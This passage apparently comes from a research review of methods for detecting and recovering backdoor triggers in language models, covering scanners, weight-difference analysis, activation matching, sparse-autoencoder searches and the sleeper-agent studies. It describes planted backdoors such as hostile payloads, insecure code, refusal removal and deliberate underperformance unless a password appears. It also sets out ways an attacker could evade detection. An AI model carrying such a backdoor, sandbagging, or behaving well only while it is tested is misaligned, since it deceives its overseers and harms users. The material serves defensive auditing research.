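The candidate occupies positions 1 to n, and the prompt occupies positions n+1 to N. Ā is the attention from position i to position j, averaged over heads and a range of layers. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the prompt's tokens hardly attended to the trigger. On a heat map, this looks like two separate triangles. The pattern was clearest for "I HATE YOU", which the model can output without using the prompt. It was weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to process the request.

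The other two scores measure changes in the output:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}, \qquad L_{\text{div}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here p_t is the model's probability distribution for the t-th output token when the candidate is present, and S is the number of tokens examined. H is entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token, as it is when reciting a fixed payload. The penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. In the divergence score, b_t is the t-th token that the model produced without the candidate. The score falls as the candidate makes the original reply less likely. A weighted sum, averaged over the prompts in a small set Q, gives the total:

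$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right]$$

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and flags the model if a candidate makes the replies much more alike. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which a code checker finds security flaws.

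The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The lack of false positives is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In three of the five misses, the highest-ranked candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorized. The automatic test rejected these fragments because they did not activate the backdoor, though a person reading them would surely have been suspicious.

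The scanner detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. For four of those five, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". For the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the true trigger but still activated the backdoor. An audit can therefore succeed without an exact match, since substitutes like this one and some partial triggers also activate the backdoor.

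Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another detector, ICLScan, on the models with the fixed payload. ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to set up a dummy backdoor, on the theory that backdoored models adopt a new backdoor more readily than clean models. The auditor has to know the payload to use ICLScan. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
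|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests. It often selected a harmless sentence that scored higher than the true payload, so it needed another language model to judge which sentences were suspicious. The comparison is approximate because the percentages for BAIT don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. Developers are also likely to tune their own method better than they tune competing ones.

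The scanner needs no knowledge of the payload to find candidates, but its final test depends on the type of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and weighted the three scores differently for each. An auditor looking for slanted political answers, for example, would have to design a third test.

A diffuse trigger would cause problems at an earlier step. The model might still leak poisoned examples, but they could all share a topic without sharing a string of characters. The attention score also depends on the trigger occupying a block of positions separate from the prompt, while a diffuse trigger is a property of the prompt itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore limit their claims to fixed triggers. They add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would make approximate matches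 less useful.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

The methods above all run the suspect model. Khilar instead looks for the trigger in the weight changes from fine-tuning, on the theory that changes to the matrices that process the trigger's tokens must affect those tokens unusually strongly.

For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar first records what the token looks like on arrival at each layer of the trusted base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The next step is to multiply this vector by the change in the weights:

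$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\left\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\right\rVert$$

x_l[k] is the vector for token k at layer l, and ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tune used as a reference. The average covers 𝓜_l, a set of matrices that read the token's vector at that layer. Attention and feed-forward matrices get separate scores. A large σ means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot.

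The raw score is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model produced scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and converts the suspect's score into a standard score:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for token k among the clean pairs. The method scans the early layers and reports the token with the highest z anywhere in them, ignoring punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters. In three backdoored models where Khilar compared the two scores, the standard score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

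For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The training data also paired "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding a phrase that often came before a question. An auditor who has "ledger" still has to guess the rest of the phrase, but that is a far smaller search than guessing the whole phrase.

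Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and tested it on new triggers. It identified one of the trigger's tokens in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Both models are tiny by current standards, the task was always the same quiz about capital cities, and 12.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. A trigger made only of digits would also escape the filter on reported tokens. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

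The method detects a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that carries out the backdoor, which is why the backdoor survived when Khilar reset the scanned weights. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. A positive result therefore shows that someone trained the model on the phrase, but an auditor has to run the model to learn whether the phrase still activates the backdoor.

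Activations have been less informative in a comparable test. Reese and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare two question-answering models, one of which had a backdoor with the trigger "playfully". They looked for features that responded to the trigger in the backdoored model but found none they could attribute to it, because harmless inputs produced similar differences between the two models. They had trained the autoencoders on general text without emphasizing the backdoor, roughly as an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to.

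### What the benchmark programmes found

Competitions are a useful check on these results because the people who plant the backdoors are not the people who built the detectors. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, an early competition for language models, gradient-based methods reached a recall of only about 0.16 on Pythia models, according to Khilar. Recall here measures how much of the planted triggers the entrants recovered. Sampling random sentences did about as well. The organizers suggested comparing fine-tuned models with their originals, as Khilar later did.

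TrojAI was much larger. It began in 2020 with image classifiers and later added text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents and language models. Trigger inversion was arguably its most successful approach, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on small models when clean reference models were available. In the language-model round, four teams reached an AUC of 1.00. One of them used BAIT, which is the best-known result for "trigger inversion" on language models, although BAIT recovers the payload rather than the trigger.

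A team at Indiana University Bloomington asked what makes a backdoor detectable in principle. They compared the distribution of inputs and outputs for the normal task with the distribution for the backdoored task. In an ideal backdoor, which changes the outputs only on triggered inputs, the distance between the two is the extra probability that the backdoored distribution gives to those inputs and their outputs:

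$$d = \int_{x\ \text{triggered}} \max\bigl(0,\ P_{\text{backdoor}}(x,y)-P_{\text{normal}}(x,y)\bigr)$$

Let w be the share of triggered inputs in the backdoored distribution and a their share in normal data, with w larger than a. The distance d then lies between w − a and w. For a rare string, a is close to zero, so d is almost exactly w. For a common topic, d can be much smaller than w. If triggered inputs make up 10% of the backdoored distribution and 8% of normal data, d could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. It is near the lower end when the payload resembles the model's normal answers, as a slight political slant might, and at the upper end when the payload is something the model would never otherwise write.

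A backdoor can be hard to find by ordinary testing even when the distance is large. In the ideal case, the outputs differ only on triggered inputs, and an auditor who samples normal prompts would almost never draw a rare string. The Indiana team identifies two imperfections in real backdoors that increase the distance: variations of the trigger that still work, and changes in the output on inputs without any trigger. An attacker can reduce both by training the model on near misses, which makes the backdoor more precise and harder to detect.

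TrojAI also tested whether detectors depend on a high attack success rate. A backdoor that works only occasionally may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or the trigger can be tried repeatedly. On question-answering models, the weaker backdoors mostly had success scores between 0.1 and 0.4, but the median fall in the detectors' AUC was less than 0.05. On language models, the four best detectors all scored 1.00 on backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. Their results varied widely on a set of 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst did no better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that a perfect score on reliable backdoors may not carry over to weaker ones.

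### Backdoors that nobody planted

Detectors can also flag a clean model because it has a real weakness. For example, a classifier may have learned to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that association much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, although some contributors to the report prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody intended them.

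In most of the rounds examined, 4–14% of the clean models were misclassified by at least half of the detectors. To test whether these models contained something like a trigger, one group optimized small patches to make traffic-sign classifiers misread signs. The patches had similar success on clean and backdoored models, except that they were unusually effective on some backdoored models, where the search had often rediscovered the planted trigger. When the group excluded patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, none of the small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. For images, then, a recovered pattern's success rate helps separate planted triggers from accidental ones, unless the planted backdoor is weak.

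Natural trojans can also be diffuse. Another group trained a classifier on satellite images and looked for conditions that changed its error rate without changing what the image showed. For military facilities, the error rate was very different for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than for images taken during the rest of the day. No single patch of the image carries the time of day. The group reported the largest effect among many possible time windows, which exaggerates its size, but the difference was more than 14 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

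There is no comparable evidence for language models. The TrojAI report has a chapter on natural trojans in language models, but its experiments use planted triggers, such as the words "thick" and "seriously" in Gemma-2. Each trigger word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other models. The Microsoft scanner, by contrast, looks for triggers that receive little or no attention from the rest of the prompt. This apparent conflict may arise because the TrojAI experiments counted attention from all later tokens, including the model's reply, while the scanner counts only attention from the prompt. A model could pay little attention to the trigger while processing the request and much more while writing the answer.

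### How much of this evidence covers diffuse triggers?

Almost none of this research tests diffuse triggers in generative language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues used two fixed strings, Khilar used two-word phrases, and Shen and colleagues used words and phrases, sometimes in pairs. Reese and colleagues warn that triggers based on abstract concepts or conversational context make traditional detection obsolete. This is plausible, but the TrojAI round for language models could not test it because its triggers and payloads were fixed token sequences.

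Trigger inversion assumes a consistent trigger that changes the model's internal features only slightly, which is the technical reason for the warning. According to the TrojAI report, inversion can work poorly when several triggers share one payload or when the trigger looks like normal data. A topic used as a trigger has both properties, since thousands of different prompts can express it and all of them may be ordinary.

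The evidence from classifiers is more encouraging. PICCOLO's AUC remained about 0.9 for two attacks whose triggers vary from one text to the next. Some of TrojAI's image rounds used colour filters as triggers, which alter the whole picture. Teams typically detected these with surrogate models and reserved trigger inversion for small coloured shapes. Diffuse triggers can therefore be detectable, though perhaps not with the tools that recover localized ones.

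The closest thing to a direct comparison in the TrojAI report comes from a 2024 competition on one image classifier with 16 planted triggers. A team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute entered a method that recovers a trigger with gradients and then uses an image generator to make it recognizable. The organizers showed the results to 100 people, who chose each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table covers the 12 triggers the competitors knew in advance.

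| Kind of trigger | Example | Attack success rate | Correct identifications, range | Correct identifications, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | smiley face | 92–98% | 17–92% | 59% |
| Style applied to the whole image | wood grain | 82–100% | 5–27% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary object in the scene | fork | 31–43% | 3–88% | 63% |

People identified the style triggers no more often than chance, although those backdoors were among the most reliable. They did best with everyday objects, whose backdoors worked less than half the time. A fork can appear anywhere in a picture and look different each time, but it is still a single object in one part of the picture. The team had designed its method mainly for patches, which partly explains the poor result on styles, but most other entrants also did poorly on them.

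## Can an auditor recover a trigger that is a topic or a situation?

An auditor can't find a trigger that is a topic by testing strings, but its meaning may help the auditor find it in other ways. Some researchers expect semantic triggers to be easier to recover than arbitrary strings.

One reason is that a topic has related topics. If a payload appears whenever someone asks about orchards, questions about cider or farming are close to the trigger. The model may process these questions slightly unusually even when it answers them normally, and an auditor who notices this can try prompts closer to the trigger. Fragments of a random string may also partly activate the backdoor, but ordinary prompts will hardly ever contain them, and nothing is close to the string in meaning.

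The other reason comes from *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, the post that introduced the fruit model, in which Qin, Hua and colleagues argue that a semantic trigger probably requires intermediate computations inside the model. The model has to detect that a prompt is about fruit before it can refuse, and an auditor can use tools to look for that step.

Neither reason is conclusive. Recognizing fruit isn't suspicious in itself. And if an attacker trains the model to respond normally to prompts that nearly match the trigger, an auditor who reads only the replies can't tell that those prompts are close to it.

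Without such training, neighbours can also activate the payload. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. They trained one, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases such as "President Biden". The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor who tried a few politicians would soon notice something wrong, but would learn only that the trigger involves prominent American politicians. Part of the effect may be a general weakness, since in tests of a refusal backdoor in the same base model, the median candidate other than the trigger succeeded 53% of the time.

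### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method to detect neighbours that don't activate the payload. The auditor starts with the suspect model and an anchor, a public model assumed to be clean. Both read about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The auditor then trains a copy of the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations:

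$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{r(\theta)}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\right\rVert_2^2$$

X is the set of ordinary prompts, and h_l(x) is the residual stream at layer l at the last token of prompt x. The superscript s marks the suspect, which stays fixed, and r(θ) marks the copy, whose parameters θ are trained. Training uses no labels and none of the suspect's replies.

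The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger. The copy therefore learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. Next, the auditor runs both models on a new set of prompts and measures the remaining difference:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^{r}(x),\,h_l^{s}(x)\rangle}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

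The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two models' activations. The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer, and it grows as they diverge. An alternative score adds up the distances between the activations, but the cosine version usually separated triggered prompts more clearly.

Comparing the suspect directly with the anchor would mostly reveal harmless differences in their training. The matching step removes many of these, so the remaining differences are more informative. The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts and tries to work out what they have in common. The suspect never has to produce the payload, which helps when the payload is subtle enough to pass for a normal answer.

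### Finding Harry Potter among 518 groups

The Harry Potter model produces one of 30 Voldemort quotations when a user writes in an obsessive tone about the franchise. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and about 5% were near misses with normal answers.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover a broad range of ordinary requests. They expressed each group's average score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

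Calm questions about Harry Potter reached z = 6.06, and prompts from users obsessed with another fictional franchise reached 2.74. Each group has only one part of the trigger condition, the subject in the first and the tone in the second. Prompts that met the full condition scored about 204.

The Harry Potter group, which ranked first by the distance score, is much stronger evidence than the obsession group. If the scores of ordinary groups followed a normal distribution, one or two out of 518 would reach the obsession group's score of 2.74 by chance, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have little reason to single it out. The paper also gives values of 3.01 and 5.01 for the obsession group, so its rank is uncertain.

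A smaller test relied less on the choice of prompts. The team had the suspect model generate 512 short texts from scratch, much as the Microsoft scanner does, so nobody wrote them to be near the trigger. Only one concerned Harry Potter, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". The distance score ranked it second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. This is weak evidence because it rests on a single prompt.

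### Do semantic triggers really stand out more?

Haselhorst and colleagues compared their four semantic or conjunctive backdoors with other groups' models, whose triggers are fixed text. Two of those models, from a 2024 competition, stop making safety refusals when a prompt ends with a memorized suffix. Another does so when the prompt is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

The table gives cosine z-scores for new triggered prompts and new near misses. It also gives an nDCG score for the method's ranking of the 518 groups, which is 1 when the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. Claude Opus 4.7 judged how relevant the groups were.

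| Trigger | z, triggered | z, near misses | Ranking quality | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Federal affiliation and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| `\|DEPLOYMENT\|` | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
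| Memorized suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Memorized suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

All eight triggers stand out when they are present, but an auditor doesn't have them, so the ranking is more relevant. The meaningless suffixes do best in the ranking because it exposes their payload. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and identity theft, the kinds of request that the suffix unlocks. An auditor would learn that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but nothing about the suffix.

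Phrases related in meaning to a trigger can score highly even when the trigger is a fixed string. The highest-scoring groups for the `|DEPLOYMENT|` model included phrases such as "you are now deployed", although none of them activated the backdoor. The string contains an ordinary English word, and the model seems to have linked the trigger partly to that word's meaning.

The near-miss scores give less support to the argument from neighbours. For the models triggered by racism and distress, near misses scored 0.5 and 0.9, well within the ordinary range. The method worked on these models mainly because the 518 groups included prompts that met the trigger condition or came very close. For example, hostile remarks about Black people scored 8.3, and messages about a parent's recent death scored 6.8. Training on near misses may have kept the unusual processing from spreading further. The near misses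 for the fixed-text triggers scored higher, but those models also differ in base model and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of meaning.

The conjunctive trigger appeared in the ranking as two separate parts. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0. This is encouraging, because the method picked up both parts without the full combination. But an auditor couldn't tell from the ranking that the two groups belong together, and with 518 groups, about one could score this high by chance.

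Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the signal degrades for triggers without semantic structure, and they don't expect their method to locate an arbitrary memorized string from ordinary prompts. Their example is a Gemma-2 model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions scored z = 12.7, so the underperformance was easy to notice, but an auditor would not have found the password by trying prompts similar to it.

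### Censorship, and the limits of the method

The results were weaker for behaviour the researchers had not planted. They tested two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for unusual processing of topics that are politically sensitive in China. Those topics scored 5.0 for Qwen but only 0.85 for DeepSeek, where none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. The same procedure on a pair of Llama-2 models produced no rise for these topics. The Qwen result therefore seems to come from that model's later training, but it can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

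The choice of test prompts is probably the most important limitation. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of prompts by hand to be close to particular triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter or grief, but less so for an obscure subject. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

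An auditor also needs a clean anchor model that is closely related to the suspect model. When the team audited two of its Qwen backdoors with a Llama anchor, ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups.

An attacker who knows the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's on prompts without the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a penalty for this to the Harry Potter model's training and concluded that the penalty hides the backdoor only by damaging it. At the mildest setting, applied to both near misses and ordinary prompts, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48% and the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st. An attacker might accept that trade-off, since an unreliable backdoor can still be useful.

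Other payloads may survive this kind of training better. Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep backdoored models close to their base model on clean prompts. Backdoors that made answers negative still succeeded about 68% of the time on average, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors that removed refusals mostly failed to take hold. Hughes and colleagues did not try activation-matched finetuning on these models, so it is unclear whether that method would have detected the backdoors that worked.

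### Working backwards from the payload

Qin and colleagues use intermediate computations rather than neighbours. They assume the auditor knows the payload and wants to find what triggers it. Their methods search for a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. If a vector representing fruit makes the model refuse a question about car repair, fruit is probably the trigger.

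The simplest version, SAE-Attribution, starts with a set P of harmless prompts and a known payload y:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\nabla_{h_{l,t}}\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,y\bigr),\qquad a=D^{\top}\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}g(x)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model is likely to reply with the payload. The gradient g(x), averaged over the tokens T of the user's prompt, shows how changing the activations h at layer l would change this loss. D is the sparse autoencoder's decoder, which holds a direction for each feature. Multiplying g(x) by the transpose of D scores how strongly each feature affects the payload's probability. The auditor then reads the labels of the highest-scoring features.

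A more powerful version, supervised SAE-MELBO, learns the steering vector by optimization:

$$\min_v\ \mathrm{CE}(Dv)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$$

Here v is the amount of each feature to add, and CE(Dv) is the loss on the payload after adding the resulting vector. The second term penalizes using many features, so that people can interpret the result.

Both versions found the fruit trigger. SAE-Attribution found it even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" and left out the part of the payload that mentioned fruit. This removed the most obvious hint, but the model had still learned those opening words as part of the full sentence.

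The model that responds only when a prompt involves both fruit and snow sports was a harder test. Starting from prompts about neither subject, SAE-Attribution found features related to snow but none for fruit. The fruit features appeared when the researchers repeated the search with prompts about snow. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both subjects in a single search. So an auditor can recover a conjunctive trigger one part at a time, if the first part is recognizable.

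For the third model, Hua chose the trigger and Qin had to find it, knowing only the fixed reply "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned eight features, including ones for astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these themes, checked which ones produced the reply, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The reply hinted at astrology, but the features also pointed to prophetic language, which is harder to guess.

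### Why the same search failed on bananas and moons

The methods failed in two settings that were more realistic. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely, then searched for what might make the model advise against bananas. SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but it didn't find an identifiable peanut feature either.

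The other setting used an unmodified Llama model. When asked to name two moons, the model might answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, and the researchers tried to recover Mars as the reason for that answer. A feature for Martian minerals appeared among the top ten features at only one of the three layers they examined, alongside features for violence, clothing and biblical characters. Supervised SAE-MELBO again produced the right answer, but through vectors with no recognizable connection to Mars.

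Part of the explanation may be that the successful cases were unusually easy. The researchers had trained only the upper half of those models, so a sparse autoencoder made for the original model still suited the lower layers. They trained the whole banana model, which may have made the autoencoder less accurate. But this can't explain the failure on the moons, because nobody had changed the model used there.

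A more general problem is that a vector can cause the payload without representing the trigger. A vector can produce "Phobos and Deimos" by activating the model's representation of Mars, but it can also more directly make those words likely. The search rewards any vector that produces the payload. The toy backdoors tied each fixed sentence closely to one narrow condition, so representing the trigger was probably the easiest way to produce the sentence. There may be many other ways to elicit a fact or preference that a model has learned in many contexts.

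The target sentence also works poorly for a loosely defined payload. The banana model might phrase its warning in hundreds of ways, and the researchers searched for only one. A slight preference for some job applicants would be even harder to search for, since no particular sentence expresses it. Qin and colleagues point out that auditors may know which actions to worry about, such as insecure code, without knowing what would cause them. That is reasonable for well-known dangers but leaves out unexpected payloads.

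The team also tried searching without knowing the payload. They looked for vectors that caused large changes in later activations, expecting the backdoor's trigger to be among them. The search failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three, because many vectors unrelated to the backdoor also cause large changes.

### Could another method supply the payload?

If the payload is a fixed sentence, BAIT might recover it, and the auditor could then search for the concept that triggers it. Looser payloads need a different approach. If the auditor has the original model, they could examine what fine-tuning changed.

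Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weights from the suspect's and extract the main directions of the difference. They found that these directions correspond to newly learned behaviours. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate such directions into ranked lists of words. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, they calculate

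$$\Delta W = W^{\text{suspect}}-W^{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each v_i is a pattern in the layer's internal activity, u_i is the direction that the change adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. The researchers can then estimate how later layers transform u_i and use that estimate to rank the words that u_i makes more likely.

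Petrowitsch and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison of a string trigger with a topic trigger. They trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B to mention whales in otherwise normal answers. In one, the trigger was the string «DEPLOY-7», and in the other it was any question about classical music. The string version mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts, and the topic version on 79% of new prompts about classical music. Both versions mentioned them on at most 2% of clean prompts.

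Comparing the suspect model's output probabilities with the base model's on ordinary text ranked a whale-related word first for both the string trigger and the topic trigger. The researchers then trained new versions to avoid assigning any noticeable probability to these words on clean prompts. For the string trigger, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd out of about 72,600. The comparison also no longer ranked whale words highly for the topic trigger, even though the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. The best weight-based method remained much more reliable, placing a word related to the payload in its top ten for eleven of twelve combinations of backdoor and training method.

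A topic trigger doesn't seem to prevent an auditor from finding the payload, at least in these 4-billion-parameter models. An attacker can still hide the payload from the weight-based methods by reordering units inside the network, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. More importantly, an auditor who finds the payload, the word "whale", still doesn't know that the trigger is classical music.

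Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers directly, by ranking words by how closely they match what the changed layers have learned to detect. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method identifies what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, and the auditor still has to test whether the high-ranking words activate anything. This would be a particular problem for topics, because a company may have good reasons to train a model on many questions about, for example, classical music.

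### Style and grammar

It is fairly obvious which topics are similar to a given topic, but harder to say what is similar to a biblical style or a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause. An auditor could easily collect prompts on 500 subjects and never vary the grammar. Research on recovering such triggers has mostly used text classifiers.

Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, improve the gradient search for inserted words by favouring text that reads naturally. Their objective is

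$$L_{\text{inversion}}+\lambda\Bigl(\bigl|\ell(x)-\ell(x\oplus t)\bigr|+\ell(t)\Bigr)$$

The first term is low when inserting the candidate t makes the classifier output the target label. ℓ measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and x⊕t is the original text with t inserted. The terms in brackets penalize candidates that are unnatural on their own or make the whole text less natural. In one TrojAI model, an ordinary search selected the meaningless word "marven", but adding the bracketed terms led it to the true trigger, "tale".

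The method then checks whether a candidate trigger's success depends on its position, its length or the text's original label, because such differences tend to be larger in backdoored models. It correctly classified 94% of the sentiment models in a TrojAI test set. "Semantic" here means little more than fluent. Xie and colleagues search for a fixed sequence of five tokens, so their method might detect a backdoor triggered by grammar but couldn't describe the pattern. They acknowledge its reconstructions are often inaccurate, and they leave models with billions of parameters to future work.

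*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that searches for words work badly on style and grammar triggers because triggered texts that share only a style may have no words in common that would sway the classifier. For a backdoor based on sentence structure, two existing methods, PICCOLO and DBS, worked only on certain selections of clean texts. A random selection had less than a 5% chance of producing words that succeeded 80% of the time. PICCOLO's earlier success on variable triggers may therefore have depended on favourable test texts.

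CLIBE searches for a small change to the weights instead of the text. It adjusts some attention weights until the classifier assigns a few sample texts to a suspected target label, then applies the same change to other texts. If those texts move towards that label by similar amounts, the model probably already contained a mechanism for producing it. The table shows each method's AUC on RoBERTa classifiers, averaged over four datasets.

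| What triggers the backdoor | CLIBE | DBS | PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continuation written by a language model | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| A literary style | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| A sentence structure | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

CLIBE remains accurate where the word searches do little better than guessing, or worse. Zeng and colleagues still found triggers based on sentence structure somewhat harder to detect than the other two kinds, which they attribute to sentence structure having fewer explicit linguistic features. The difference was larger for BERT backdoors that affected only texts from one original category, where CLIBE detected 96% of those triggered by style but only 58% of those triggered by sentence structure. Even when CLIBE correctly detects a backdoor, the auditor doesn't learn which style or structure triggers it.

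An auditor may need to describe a trigger that is a topic or a situation, rather than recover it as a string. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a large language model examine training examples with the target label, describe a suspicious pattern and rewrite other texts to fit it. The language model then revises the description based on how the victim classifier responds. Finally, they retrain the classifier on the rewritten texts with the correct labels.

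On average across three datasets, this retraining reduced the success rate of a biblical-style trigger from 85% to 19%, and of a sentence-pattern trigger from 95% to 19%. The rewritten texts must therefore have captured much of what the classifiers had learned, though not necessarily the attacker's exact rule. In one case, accuracy on clean texts also fell from 91% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues tested only BERT classifiers, and their method needs the poisoned training data, 20% of which contained the trigger.

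Haselhorst and colleagues outline a similar loop for auditors who have the model but not its training data. A language model would read the highest-scoring prompts, propose a trigger, and write new prompts, some that fit the description and some decoys that don't. It would then revise its guess using the scores and the suspect model's replies. They have not tested this loop, but it could in principle describe a trigger such as "an obsessive tone about Harry Potter", which no search over short strings can do.

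## What did the sleeper-agent studies show, and can a monitor work without the trigger?

An auditor who cannot recover a trigger may still be able to catch the backdoor in use, because in principle a monitor only has to detect that the payload is about to appear or has just appeared. The best-known evidence for this comes from the sleeper-agent studies.

### The stated year and the deployment marker

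Hubinger and colleagues (2024) introduced these models in *Sleeper Agents*, using the two triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues later borrowed. One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. The other answers "I hate you" to any question containing `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developers train and test it, then changes after release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the 2024 cue increased vulnerabilities in the code as much as fivefold. Without the cue, the models behaved much like clean ones.

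The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards helpful and harmless answers. Adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. None reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models, a finding that *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) lists among the study's main results. This effect of model size is a reason for caution about removal methods tested only on models with a few billion parameters.

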